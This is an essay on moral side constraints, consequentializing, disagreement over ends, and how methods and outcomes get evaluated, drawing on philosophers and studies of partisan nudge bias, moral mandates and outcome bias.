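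Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called such prohibitions side constraints, because they limit how people may pursue their goals and are not themselves goals. He argued that sacrificing one person for others uses him to benefit them, and that no larger being exists who both suffers the loss and receives the benefit.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler raised a puzzle about all such constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates it with three men who have each made a promise. If Abe breaks his, he will prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Under common-sense morality, Abe must not break his promise, but if broken promises are bad, two of them must be worse than one, other things being equal. It seems strange that a rule against breaking promises should lead to more broken promises. The same puzzle arises when killing one person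 is the only way to stop someone else from killing five.

Nagel's account helps a little, because Abe aims only at his own breach. But constraints also seem to forbid Abe to break one promise today so that he won't break two next week. All three breaches would be his own, so his special responsibility for his own acts doesn't explain why today's act matters more than next week's.

Frances Kamm looks instead at the victim. According to S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, she holds that people are inviolable, meaning that their status makes it impermissible to treat them in certain ways. A murderer violates his victims but can't take this status from them, because killing them was still impermissible. If morality permitted killing one person to prevent five murders, however, none of the six would have the status. On Kamm's account, forbidding the killing can therefore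 express concern for everyone, including the five. But the five might prefer to have a lower status and stay alive, and Kamm has to explain why their preference shouldn't decide the matter.

The puzzle is less pressing for someone who accepts constraints because people make mistakes. A man who thinks he must kill one person to prevent five killings is usually mistaken. A rule against killing for that reason may lead to fewer killings overall, even though it could lead to more in an imagined case.

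### Counting the wrongness of the act as part of the outcome

Some philosophers have tried to keep constraints while still judging acts by their outcomes. They count a wrong act, such as breaking a promise, as a bad part of the outcome, which is known as consequentializing. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) describes the method as taking whatever is relevant to right and wrong under a rival theory and using it to rank outcomes. For example, a consequentialist could imitate a religious believer by ranking every outcome in which he breaks one of the Ten Commandments below every outcome in which he doesn't.

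Counting broken promises as bad doesn't solve Abe's problem, since two breaches are still worse than one. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed that the ranking could depend on who is doing the ranking. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promise, so he may rank his own breach as worse than two by other people. For example, if each person values his own breach at −5 and anyone else's at −1, Abe would value two breaches by others at −2 in total, which is better than −5 for his own.

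| Who ranks | Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl break theirs | Abe breaks his promise, Bert and Carl keep theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Abe | −2 | −5 |
| Bert | −6 | −1 |
| A bystander | −2 | −1 |

Abe should now keep his promise, which agrees with common sense. The weight of 5 gives this result only when fewer than five other promises are at stake, and an absolute constraint would need an infinite weight. The values would also have to depend on the date to forbid Abe from breaking one promise today to avoid breaking two next week.

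This procedure creates a serious problem for anyone who wants to compare methods by their outcomes. Abe, Bert and the bystander accept the same moral theory and agree on every fact, but applying the procedure to that theory gives them a new dispute over *v*. Abe ranks the two outcomes one way, and the others rank them the opposite way. Each of them can use his own ranking to decide what to do himself, but if they have to choose a method together, they have three rankings and none is neutral.

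A similar problem arises between someone who accepts a constraint and someone who doesn't. Suppose two health officials are comparing a truthful vaccination campaign expected to save 90 lives with a deceptive one expected to save 100. One believes the state must never deceive its citizens, and the other doesn't. They can agree that the deceptive campaign saves more lives and then argue about whether they may use it. But if the first official subtracts 50 for the deception, giving that campaign a score of 50, the other will reject the scale, and they will no longer agree on which campaign has the better outcome.

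Leaving the deception out of the score would favour the second official, so a simple count of lives is not neutral either. Schroeder describes a similar case in health economics. Economists measure ill health in disability-adjusted life years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. In 1996 Christopher Murray considered adjusting the measure for how fairly health is distributed. He cited evidence that most people care about this, but left the measure unadjusted because the evidence conflicted and the reasons were contentious. This favoured, by default, people who cared only about the total, and officials who read such figures may not realise that they leave out distribution. The two health officials would do better to report the lives and the deception separately, so that each could see what the other was weighing.

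James Dreier thinks less is at stake. He holds that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist equivalent that forbids the same acts. He considers the two to be the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. In his view, when we call an outcome better, we are only saying that people should choose it.

Schroeder answers with a theory that Nozick discussed, on which people should maximise the happiness of all living things but never sacrifice a human being for others. Happiness comes in degrees, and more for one creature can make up for less for another, whereas the rule against sacrifice only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory has good reason to use "good" for the happiness alone. She can then say that a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes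 acts wrongly but brings about a better result. In Dreier's notation she would have to call the result worse, and she would lose a way of describing what troubles her about the case.

Schroeder also points out that Portmore and Dreier can't both be right. Portmore recommends the consequentialist version of a theory as more attractive than the original, which it couldn't be if the two were the same theory.

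### Rules that other people can rely on

Even a judge who never made mistakes might have a reason to follow rules, though the argument from error would not apply. Suppose Alice considers lending Bob money. She gains $10 if he repays and loses $100 if he doesn't. Bob is generous and always right about where money would do the most good, and one time in five he would find a better use for Alice's money than returning it. Alice would lose an average of $12 on each loan, so she doesn't lend. She would lend only if the chance of repayment were above about 91%. Bob would get the loan if he were known to always repay, rather than to decide each time where the money would do the most good.

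If everyone behaved like Bob, the damage could spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a society whose members try to calculate the overall good before every act, and know that their neighbours do the same with a bias towards themselves. They might fear that anyone would lie, steal or even attack them after conveniently concluding that it served the overall good. John Harsanyi and others argued that trust would break down in such a society, while Peter Singer and David Lewis argued that it wouldn't. Someone who calculated carefully would count the trust he destroys, so he would have good reason to keep most promises. He would have less reason to keep a promise he could break secretly, and Alice would know that when she decided whether to lend.

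Predictability matters most when people disagree about ends. If Bob decides by outcomes, Alice has to know what he values and what he believes about the facts to predict what he will do. If he follows a rule, she only has to know the rule. She can lend him money if he reliably repays his debts, even if she thinks his favourite causes are worthless. Similarly, a religious minority can live under a government that despises its faith, as long as the government reliably keeps to a rule against closing places of worship.

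But a predictable rule can still be bad. People who grow up under a rule that women must obey men also know what to expect of each other. Predictability is a reason to have some list of banned methods and to avoid changing it often, but it doesn't help anyone decide which methods to ban. Enemies can rely on the list too. If a government announces that it will never storm a building with hostages inside, kidnappers will take hostages into buildings. Whether the announcement is still worth making depends on its results.

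### Whether a list escapes the dispute over ends

People who choose a list of forbidden methods by its consequences have to decide which consequences are good, so those who can't agree on an end may not be able to agree on a list instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives figures for two distributions of welfare. Suppose they are the results of two codes of rules. Under one code, 10,000 people have 1 unit of welfare each and 100,000 have 10. Under the other, the smaller group has 8 each and the larger group has 9. Someone who compares total welfare would choose the first code, which has 1,010,000 units against 980,000. Someone who counts the welfare of the worse-off group five times over would choose the second, which then has 1,300,000 against 1,050,000.

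Disagreement about ends matters more for some rules than for others. A ban on attacking innocent people would do well on almost any view of what is good, so people with different ends can often agree on it, even if their reasons differ. They are more likely to disagree about rules on property or inheritance, which affect how much each group has.

People can also disagree about what the words mean in a list of banned methods that isn't based on outcomes. Nearly everyone accepts a rule against stealing, but people disagree about what counts as theft. Nozick thought that taxing earnings from work was on a par with forced labour, while many supporters of public hospitals think that taxpayers owe the money. Both could accept a list that says "do not steal" and still disagree about taxes.

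The exceptions cause more trouble, because almost every list of forbidden methods has some. Most people who believe in constraints allow killing to prevent a great enough catastrophe. Kamm suggests writing the limit into the constraint, so that it might forbid killing one person to save fewer than 50. That keeps the constraint absolute in form, but someone still has to choose the number by weighing lives against the wrong of killing.

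When people disagree about the end, an exception for disasters can make a list of banned methods useless. Suppose two ministers agree never to jail anyone without trial except to prevent a disaster, and a province then tries to secede. One minister believes in national unity and thinks secession would be a disaster. The other thinks the province has a right to independence and would welcome it. They therefore disagree about whether the exception applies. Their agreement hasn't settled whether to jail people without trial, and each can now accuse the other of breaking it.

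Careful wording can prevent some of this. A rule against "unjust imprisonment" leaves the ministers to argue about what is unjust, but both can check whether the police have followed a rule that "nobody may be held for more than 72 hours without seeing a judge". However, the more exactly a rule describes the forbidden act, the easier the rule is to evade. The police could release a prisoner after 71 hours and immediately arrest him again. To decide whether that breaks the rule, the ministers would have to ask what the rule was for, and they may never have agreed on that.

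## Working out what the disagreement over ends is about

The two ministers may be disagreeing about secession for any of several reasons. One may expect a civil war while the other expects a peaceful separation. Or both may expect a peaceful separation, but only one of them thinks national unity is worth having for its own sake. Studying how other secessions went could help them agree if they differ about the risk of war, but it would not help much if they differ about the value of unity.

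### Five disputes that look alike

Suppose Alice and Bob sit on a city council that is considering a tax on sugary drinks. The tax would prevent some cases of diabetes, but the city's shops would lose $1 million of income a year because some customers would shop in the next town. Alice supports the tax, Bob opposes it, and each says the other has the wrong priorities. Any of five disagreements could explain this, and we can find out which by asking a well-chosen question.

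Alice and Bob may predict different results. Perhaps both think that preventing a case of diabetes is worth a loss of $20,000 to the shops, but Alice expects the tax to prevent 200 cases a year and Bob expects 20. The benefit is $4 million by her forecast and $400,000 by his. If each would change their vote if the other's forecast were right, they disagree about the probabilities and not about v. Figures from other cities could then settle the disagreement, and the council only needs to know whether the tax would prevent more than 50 cases.

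They may instead expect the same results and weigh them differently. If both expect the tax to prevent 100 cases, but Bob thinks preventing one is worth only $5,000, the benefit is $2 million to Alice and $500,000 to Bob. Someone should ask each of them how many cases the tax would have to prevent for them to accept the loss to the shops. Alice would say 50 and Bob 200, so better forecasts will make them agree only if the number is below 50 or above 200. Bob might answer that no number is enough. It is then worth asking him about a much smaller loss, because people who claim that a value is absolute tend to insist on it less when the violation is small or unlikely.

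They may also disagree about whose interests count. Most of what the city's shops lose goes to shops in the next town. Bob thinks a councillor answers to the city's residents, so he counts the full loss. Alice counts everyone in the region, so to her most of that money has only moved. If the tax prevents 40 cases worth $20,000 each, Bob sees $800,000 of benefit against a $1 million loss, while Alice sees the same benefit with almost no loss. Asking them to list whose gains and losses they counted would show why their totals differ. Similar disputes arise over whether to count animals in farming policy and future generations in climate policy.

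Or they may use one word for different ends, and so judge methods by different standards without realizing it. Suppose both voted for a plan for "better health", and the council then tries the tax for a year. New cases of diabetes fall from 300 to 200 in the richer districts and from 500 to 450 in the poorer ones. Alice calls this a success because there are 150 fewer cases. Bob thought better health included a smaller gap between rich and poor, and the gap has grown from 200 cases to 250. They could have discovered this difference earlier if each had described a successful result without using the word "health".

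Finally, Bob may reject the end outright. Someone could ask him whether he would want the tax if it worked perfectly and cost the shops nothing and, if he says no, whether he would welcome the same fall in diabetes if it happened by itself. He probably would, which means he accepts the end but objects to the method, perhaps because he thinks governments shouldn't influence what adults drink. His objection is then a constraint on the method.

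Other people reject the end itself. Suppose a government teaches a minority's children only in the national language so that the minority's own language will die out. A parent who wants the language to survive would treat evidence that the policy works as a reason to oppose it. If she and the government care about nothing else in the case, she will rank the government's preferred method last.

It makes sense to ask about predictions first, since evidence may settle those. Many disputes mix several of these disagreements, so the other questions still matter after one is answered.

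### Words that people go on arguing about

Alice and Bob could stop using the word "health" and talk instead about total cases and the gap between districts. People who argue about democracy or social justice are often unwilling to give up those words in the same way. The British philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) why such arguments never end and why they can still be rational.

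Gallie imagined a bowling game without points or judges, in which each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they think it plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, another on swerve. All of them learned the game by imitating the same admired players, whose bowling combined these qualities. Each team can therefore claim to carry on the original way of playing, and no general principle decides between them.

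He thought a concept works like this if it meets seven conditions. It praises an achievement, the achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably rank those parts differently. Nobody can predict what will count as the achievement when circumstances change. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. All sides accept the authority of a common model, which he called an exemplar. Finally, it must be plausible that their competition sustains or develops the original achievement.

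Democracy was one of his examples. It can mean mainly that the majority can choose and remove governments, that all citizens have an equal opportunity to reach office, or that citizens continuously take part in politics. Suppose a country considers choosing its legislators by lottery, as many courts choose jurors. Someone who cares most about equal access to office may rank the lottery above elections, while someone who cares most about removing governments will rank it below, because voters can't vote out legislators they never elected. The two could agree on everything that would happen under a lottery and still disagree about which method is more democratic.

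A contested concept differs from a muddle in that the people arguing over it share a common model. If one official uses "growth" to mean population and another uses it to mean income, they can use two words and stop arguing. Rival believers in democracy all claim to continue a long tradition of revolts against inequality, and many of them trace their ideas to the French Revolution. Using two words wouldn't settle their dispute, because each side thinks its own reading is the true continuation.

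It is less clear that their competition does any good. Gallie himself asked whether quarrels over democracy might simply inflame conflicts between nations. He also doubted that the power to remove governments is essential to democracy, since a government might respond to public opinion without it. A critic can reply that a government nobody can remove is free to ignore public opinion.

Gallie thought these arguments could be rational even though none would convince everyone. A brilliant display of fast bowling may convert a supporter who was already wavering, while others are impressed but stay with their team. A successful trial of a lottery might likewise give a doubtful voter good reason to change her mind without giving everyone else enough reason to change theirs. Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as contested would stop treating their opponents as lunatics and would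 argue better. He conceded that some might instead give up on persuasion and turn to force, but he thought such people had always preferred quick victories.

### Making the end more specific

A council has to choose a method even if the argument over ends never finishes. In *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), the American philosopher Henry Richardson proposed a way to make vague principles usable. People often try to deduce a decision from a general principle, which may be too vague to yield one, or they weigh several principles by intuition, which makes their reasons hard to check. Richardson suggested adding detail to the principle, such as who should act, when, by what means and for whom. Anyone who satisfies the narrower version should also satisfy the original, and the new version should fit with its supporters' other beliefs.

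Ends can be treated in the same way. The council might replace "better health" with "fewer new cases of diabetes within five years, without a wider gap between rich and poor districts". Alice would then have to decide whether to accept the condition about the gap before the council tried the tax and she saw the figures. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo, 2016) examines Richardson's method as a way to keep a stable connection between an ethical theory and its applications. The council needs a similar connection, because a vague aim lets either side change its standard later and still claim to have kept to the plan.

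Specifying an end may reveal a dispute without settling it. Alice could propose the same sentence without the words about the gap, and both versions would be reasonable ways to make "better health" more precise. Nor can anyone expect to specify an end completely. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* defends the view that nobody can fully state how moral properties depend on ordinary facts, so new cases may always require further judgement. But the council only needs a definition of health precise enough to distinguish the methods it is considering.

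Specifying an end also assumes that people agree on what problem they are trying to solve. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that social problems are "wicked", meaning that there is no definitive way to state them and that each way of stating them already favours some solutions. For example, people who blame street crime on too few police will want to hire more, while those who blame it on too few jobs or too many guns will want other solutions.

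The drinks tax has the same difficulty. If the council asks how to make people drink less sugar, it will compare taxes with warning labels. If it asks why fresh food costs so much in the poorer districts, it will compare grocery subsidies with better bus routes. Whoever states the problem therefore influences which methods the council compares and how it measures success. Before the council lists its options, Alice and Bob should each say what they think the problem is, and the list should include methods for addressing each problem they name.

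Rittel and Webber concluded that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good, and that it makes no sense to talk about optimal solutions to its problems without severe qualifications. That is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who claims to have found the best policy, but officials can still make qualified comparisons. For example, they can find out whether a tax reduces diabetes more than labels do at the same cost, even if some of them think the council should be working on food prices.

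### Whether people are judging the method at all

All these questions depend on people being able to say which ends they care about. Kristiansen and Zanna (1994), in *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes*, reviewed evidence that people sometimes choose the values after they have formed an attitude. The attitude may originally come from their values, but once they hold it, it can affect which values they consider relevant. Bob might dislike the tax because a rival proposed it, and only then become concerned about shopkeepers.

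Asking people to state their ends can also make them disagree more. Michael Kurschilgen of UniDistance, a Swiss university, worked on a laboratory experiment with people who held different ideals of fairness. Some of them had to state their moral views as if they didn't know what position they would occupy. This made their choices less selfish but more polarised, and learning what their peers chose didn't reduce the polarisation. An honest discussion of ends may therefore leave a council more divided, although its members will be less likely to defend their own interests.

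Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, directly tested whether people judge a method by the end they see it serving. They studied nudges, which influence behaviour without restricting choices or changing incentives much, such as an employer automatically enrolling workers in a pension but letting them opt out. The British left had complained about nudges under a conservative government, while in the United States mainly the right had complained about them under Barack Obama.

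In the first of four studies, 462 American adults each read about five nudges. The researchers randomly matched the nudges with two liberal ends (food stamps and safe-sex education), two conservative ends (tax breaks on capital gains and teaching intelligent design) and one description without a particular end. They explicitly told participants to put the example aside and rate each nudge as a general approach to policy. Liberals still gave higher ratings to nudges with liberal examples, and conservatives to nudges with conservative ones. The researchers called this partisan nudge bias.

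The other studies used only automatic enrolment. In the second, everyone read about the same pension law, but some read that the Bush administration had enforced it and others that the Obama administration had. The last two studies tested policymakers. The table gives the estimated bias in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings were spread.

| Participants | What the researchers varied | Bias among the very liberal | Bias among the very conservative | p-value |
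|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | Liberal or conservative end | 0.62 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| 355 US adults | Obama or Bush administration | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| 48 US mayors | Safe-sex or intelligent-design education | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.079 |

A bias of 0.62 would move a typical rating from the middle of the range to about the 73rd percentile. The p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if the example made no difference to liberals and conservatives. The mayors had the largest estimated bias, but there were too few mayors to give much confidence in that estimate. The pension result is also fragile. The researchers left out 73 people who already knew the law, and including them raises the p-value to 0.12.

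The political gap disappeared when the researchers removed the partisan information. The first study found a correlation of 0.00 between people's politics and their ratings, and with 462 participants it would probably have detected even a fairly weak one. In the pension study the correlation was −0.06, but only 120 people read the neutral version, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

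People with more libertarian views, who generally oppose government interference, still rated nudges lower when they saw no particular end (a correlation of −0.22), so they seem to have objected to the method. When participants saw a concrete end, however, their opinion of that end (a correlation of 0.30) predicted their ratings better than their libertarianism did (−0.10).

### Moral mandates and fair procedure

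People can also judge whether a procedure was fair by whether it produced the result they favoured. The psychologist Linda Skitka uses the term "moral mandate" for a strong moral stand on a particular issue that a person regards as part of who they are. In *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, Skitka and Houston (2001) gave 136 students a newspaper-style account of a murder trial. Versions of the account differed in whether the defendant was guilty, innocent or possibly either, whether the detective had been honest or had lied to get a search warrant, and whether the jury had convicted or acquitted.

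Whether the verdict matched the defendant's guilt explained 41% of the variation in how fair students thought the outcome was, while the procedure explained 3%. The detective's lie made a noticeable difference only when the students didn't know whether the defendant was guilty. On a scale from −4 to 4, they then rated the outcome at 1.04 after an honest investigation and −0.41 after a dishonest one, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Students also thought the trial procedure was less fair when it convicted an innocent man or acquitted a guilty one, even if the detective had behaved properly.

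Skitka and Houston then tried a more extreme comparison with 123 other students. In one version the defendant was executed after a trial, and in the other a victim's father shot him on the way into court. Students who knew he was guilty rated his death about equally fair in both versions, and those who knew he was innocent rated it about equally unfair. Only those who were unsure clearly preferred the trial. With around 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller preference among the others.

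Skitka (2002), in *Do the Means Always Justify the Ends*, looked for the same effect in political disputes about abortion, civil rights and immigration. She compared people's opinions of institutions before and after the institutions posed a possible threat to their moral mandates. Beforehand, people with strong mandates thought the institutions no more or less fair than anyone else did. When the Supreme Court or a state referendum might decide against them, the strength of their mandate, rather than their earlier opinion of the institution's fairness, predicted whether they thought the procedure fair and would accept the decision.

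Psychologists still disagree about how completely a moral conviction overrides concern for fair procedure. But these results suggest that a fair vote may not satisfy people with strong convictions, even if they called the voting system fair beforehand.

### Changing the end to test the verdict

Tannenbaum's experiment suggests a test people can use on themselves. They describe the method without mentioning its end and decide whether they would accept it. Then they imagine it serving an end they oppose and decide again.

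Suppose a governor wants the power to ban demonstrations near public buildings for 30 days, and her supporters know she would use it against a racist march. They should first consider the power with no particular march in mind, and then imagine a future governor using it against a march for civil rights. A supporter who rejects the power in every case probably objects to the method. One whose answer changes with the march has been judging the end, at least in part. Tannenbaum and colleagues recommend showing people examples from both political sides together, because comparing them directly makes it easier to discount the influence of each example.

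People aren't always biased when their verdict on a method changes with its end. Someone who judges a particular use of a method by its outcome has to count the end if the method achieves it. A leaflet that persuades people to vaccinate their children may be good even if an equally persuasive leaflet for cigarettes is bad. But the participants in the nudge experiments had to judge a method for general use.

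The same method can also have different side effects when it serves a different end. Automatic enrolment in a good pension helps most people who forget to opt out, but automatic enrolment in an expensive magazine subscription costs them money. Someone can reasonably accept the first and reject the second, even though both take advantage of forgetfulness.

An example can also be evidence about how officials will use a method. A conservative who learns that the Obama administration favours automatic enrolment may reasonably expect it to use the method for other liberal ends. The experiments didn't separate this kind of inference from simple dislike, so it could account for some of the partisan nudge bias.

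People can also learn about a procedure from its results. Suppose sound trials convict 5% of innocent defendants, flawed trials convict 30%, and half of all trials are flawed. Someone who learns only that a jury convicted an innocent man should think there is an 86% chance that the trial was flawed. Skitka and Houston's students had less reason to make this inference, because they already knew whether the detective had lied. They let the result change their opinion of the procedure anyway, which looks more like outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it happened to turn out.

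A verdict that depends on the end is hardest to defend when the method creates a power that others will inherit, as Stalin inherited the Cheka's machinery. The governor's supporters might value her use of the ban at 10 and her opponents' use of it at −30. If each side holds office half the time, the power is worth −10 to them on average. They should want it only if they expect their side to hold office more than three quarters of the time.

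## Choosing which outcomes to count

Before people can rank methods by their outcomes, they have to decide which outcomes to count. Someone who wants a particular answer can often get it at this stage without misstating any facts. For example, the governor's power to ban demonstrations looks good to her supporters if they leave out what her opponents would later do with it.

### Whose goals set the measures

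Evaluators usually ask whether a public programme achieved its stated goals, so whoever wrote the goals decides what to measure. Suppose a city opens a job centre to get 500 unemployed people into work, and 550 of its clients find jobs. The centre has met its goal, even if 200 of those clients took jobs that other applicants would otherwise have got.

In 1972 the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed that evaluators avoid learning a programme's goals. In goal-free evaluation, the evaluator doesn't discuss aims with the staff or read the brochures. She looks for all the programme's effects and judges them by how well they meet the needs of the people affected. *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation* (Youker, 2024) explains that Scriven got the idea from consumer magazines, which test products without asking the engineers what they were trying to make.

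In *Evaluation Focus Options*, Patton (2008) gives Scriven's reasons for evaluating a programme without knowing its goals. An evaluator who knows the goals tends to look only for intended effects. Calling unintended effects "side effects" makes them sound minor, although one of them may be the programme's main achievement. Scriven also saw no point in trying to sort out vague or conflicting goals. He argued that if a programme is achieving its goals, the evaluator will find those achievements among its effects anyway.

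When people disagree about the end, goal-free evaluation spares the evaluator from deciding whose goal is the real one, but she still has to choose which outcomes to record. At the job centre she could look at wages, commuting times, divorces or the clients' political views, and she will choose according to what she thinks matters. The evaluation theorist Marvin Alkin objected in the same year that goal-free evaluation isn't really goal-free. Patton quotes his argument that the evaluator is just free to choose a wider set of goals than the programme's own.

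Scriven could answer that the evaluator should judge which effects matter by people's needs, not by her own preferences, but people disagree about needs too. One person thinks an unemployed man needs any job, and another thinks he needs one he can support a family on. The evaluation scholar Evert Vedung left needs out of his version of the method, and Youker follows him. That makes Alkin's objection harder to answer, because under one of Youker's four principles the evaluator must determine how far each effect is positive, negative or neutral, and she can't do that without some standard. The comparison with shopping obscures this problem, because a family buying a car can ignore the designers' goals and use its own, while a job centre serves thousands of people who want different things.

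Barry MacDonald's *Evaluation and the Control of Education* (1974) relates styles of evaluation to the political positions they imply. A bureaucratic evaluator accepts the aims of the officials in charge, an autocratic one relies on expert judgement, and a democratic one informs the whole community and represents several sets of values. Scriven's evaluator avoids being bureaucratic in this sense, but she could easily become autocratic.

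Even so, an evaluator who doesn't know the goals is less likely to miss an effect just because nobody intended it. Most people who use the method seem to want it for this modest purpose. In *What, How, and Why?*, Youker (2019) compared 12 goal-free evaluations and found that 11 supplemented a goal-based evaluation. Ten used loosely structured interviews, typically asking participants and others involved what had changed. Only one, an approach to international development called PADev, had people rank the outcomes together to decide which were most significant. The sample was small and not random, but PADev's extra step is sensible when people dispute the end. The evaluator can look for effects without knowing the goals, and the people affected can then say which effects matter to them.

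### Whether the method is part of the result

The evaluator at the job centre can describe its services separately from their effects. The educational theorist Gert Biesta thinks this separation fails in schools. In *Why "What Works" Won't Work* (2007), he criticised evidence-based education, a movement to choose teaching methods from research on their effects, much as doctors choose treatments. A drug can cure a patient who doesn't understand how it works, but pupils have to make sense of what a teacher does, and they learn from the way she treats them as well as from the lesson.

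Biesta borrows an example from the philosopher David Carr. Even if research proved that hitting children was the most effective way to stop them misbehaving, hitting them would still teach them that people may use violence to get their way. The punishment is part of the children's education, so a school can't decide what it wants them to learn and then treat the choice of punishment as a separate, technical matter.

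Biesta argued that calling a method effective means little until someone says what it is effective for. He concluded that evidence-based practice reduces educational decisions to questions about effectiveness and gives fewer people a chance to take part in those decisions. In his view, education is a moral and political practice that people need to keep debating democratically.

An obvious reply is to count the lesson in violence as an outcome. Researchers could compare how often children hit each other in schools with and without corporal punishment, and a large enough difference would be a reason not to use it. On this view, Biesta has shown only that studies of discipline should measure a punishment's other effects as well as its effect on discipline.

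Defenders of evidence-based practice also reject his picture of medicine. David Sackett and colleagues (1996) wrote in *Evidence based medicine* that doctors should combine research with clinical expertise and attention to each patient's preferences. Patients also interpret what doctors do, and a frightened patient may stop taking her pills. Research on teaching doesn't have to treat pupils as machines either. A method can make a result more likely without guaranteeing it, and how pupils understand the method can affect the odds.

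These replies work for corporal punishment, where the objectionable lesson is a further effect that someone could measure. They work less well when the method is itself an instance of the end. Suppose a school wants its pupils to share in governing their community, and lets them vote on the school rules. Voting at 12 may make them better citizens at 30, but it is also a way of sharing in government now. A consequentialist can count this participation as an outcome, since an action is usually included among its own consequences. She doesn't need the agent-relative values required to consequentialize a constraint, but she can't use a trial to determine how much the participation is worth.

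In *Why 'What Works' Still Won't Work*, Biesta (2010) proposed value-based education as an alternative to evidence-based education, partly to help teachers resist unreasonable expectations about evidence. A teacher who values confident readers still needs evidence about which methods produce them. Biesta's stronger point is about who chooses the outcomes. If a ministry chooses test scores and then publishes a list of what works, it has decided what schools should aim for without asking parents who wanted something else.

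### Expected results and actual results

Even after people agree on what to count, they may confuse how a method turned out with how good it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, showed in five experiments that people do this even when they know the odds. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case involved a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Each student rated this decision twice, with other cases in between, once after reading that the operation succeeded and once after reading that the man died. The students knew the risk both times, so the result gave them no new information about the quality of the decision.

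Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average after a success. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9%. They gave equal ratings in the rest, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

Other experiments used gambles. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. When asked, students said outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, but they let outcomes affect their own ratings anyway.

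Twenty students is a small sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 adults recruited online. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer.

| Study | Who decided to operate | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
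| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The gaps were larger this time, at 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. Even the 44 participants who said that the outcome should not count gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Most of the others thought that it should count, so unlike the students in 1988, they were not breaking their own standard. Baron and Hershey would say that the standard is wrong.

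FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the original study. The replication also used a single scenario, so the size of the bias in other settings is less certain. Aiyer and colleagues cite some evidence from outside the laboratory: basketball coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn little from it.

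### Learning from a few trials

As with the flawed trials, results can be good evidence when people don't already know the odds. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck to estimate how many are red. Someone comparing two methods usually doesn't know their success rates, so she can learn from their results, though not much from only a few.

Suppose method A succeeds 70% of the time and method B 60%, and an official who doesn't know this tries each 20 times. On average A succeeds 14 times and B 12, so A leads by 2. But the lead varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 3. By the normal approximation, B ties or beats A in about 31% of such comparisons. With 200 trials of each method, that happens only about 2% of the time.

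If people who already prefer B can demand a second set of 20 trials whenever A comes out ahead, B will match or beat A in at least one of the two sets about 52% of the time. Both sides should therefore agree on the number of trials before they start.

Small trials often miss rare disasters. If a method causes a disaster in 1% of uses, 20 trials will show none about 82% of the time. An official who looks only at the trial results will then give the disaster no weight, although it may be the best reason to reject the method.

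### How far ahead to look

A method can also look better or worse depending on when someone measures its results. In the 1960s, researchers in Michigan randomly assigned 123 children from poor families to the Perry Preschool programme or to a comparison group. The programme raised the children's IQ scores at first, but most of the gain had disappeared by age eight. An evaluator who stopped there might have called it a failure. *Lifetime Effects* (Schweinhart et al., 2005) reports that by age 40, 36% of the programme group had been arrested at least five times, against 55% of the comparison group.

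There is no obvious reason to stop at 40 years either. James Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, turned this into an objection to consequentialism. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany sparing a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Ordinary acts can have effects this large. If a driver delays a couple by ten minutes, they may conceive a different child, who will have different descendants for as long as the family lasts. Foreseeable effects are a tiny part of the total, so Lenman argued that they give a consequentialist only a very weak reason to choose one act over another.

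The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in the expected value. Suppose one method will save ten more lives than another in the next few years, and its distant effects are equally likely to save 1,000 lives or to cause 1,000 deaths. The method will turn out worse half the time, but its expected advantage is still ten lives. Lenman doubted that people are entitled to treat the two possibilities as equally likely just because they know nothing about either.

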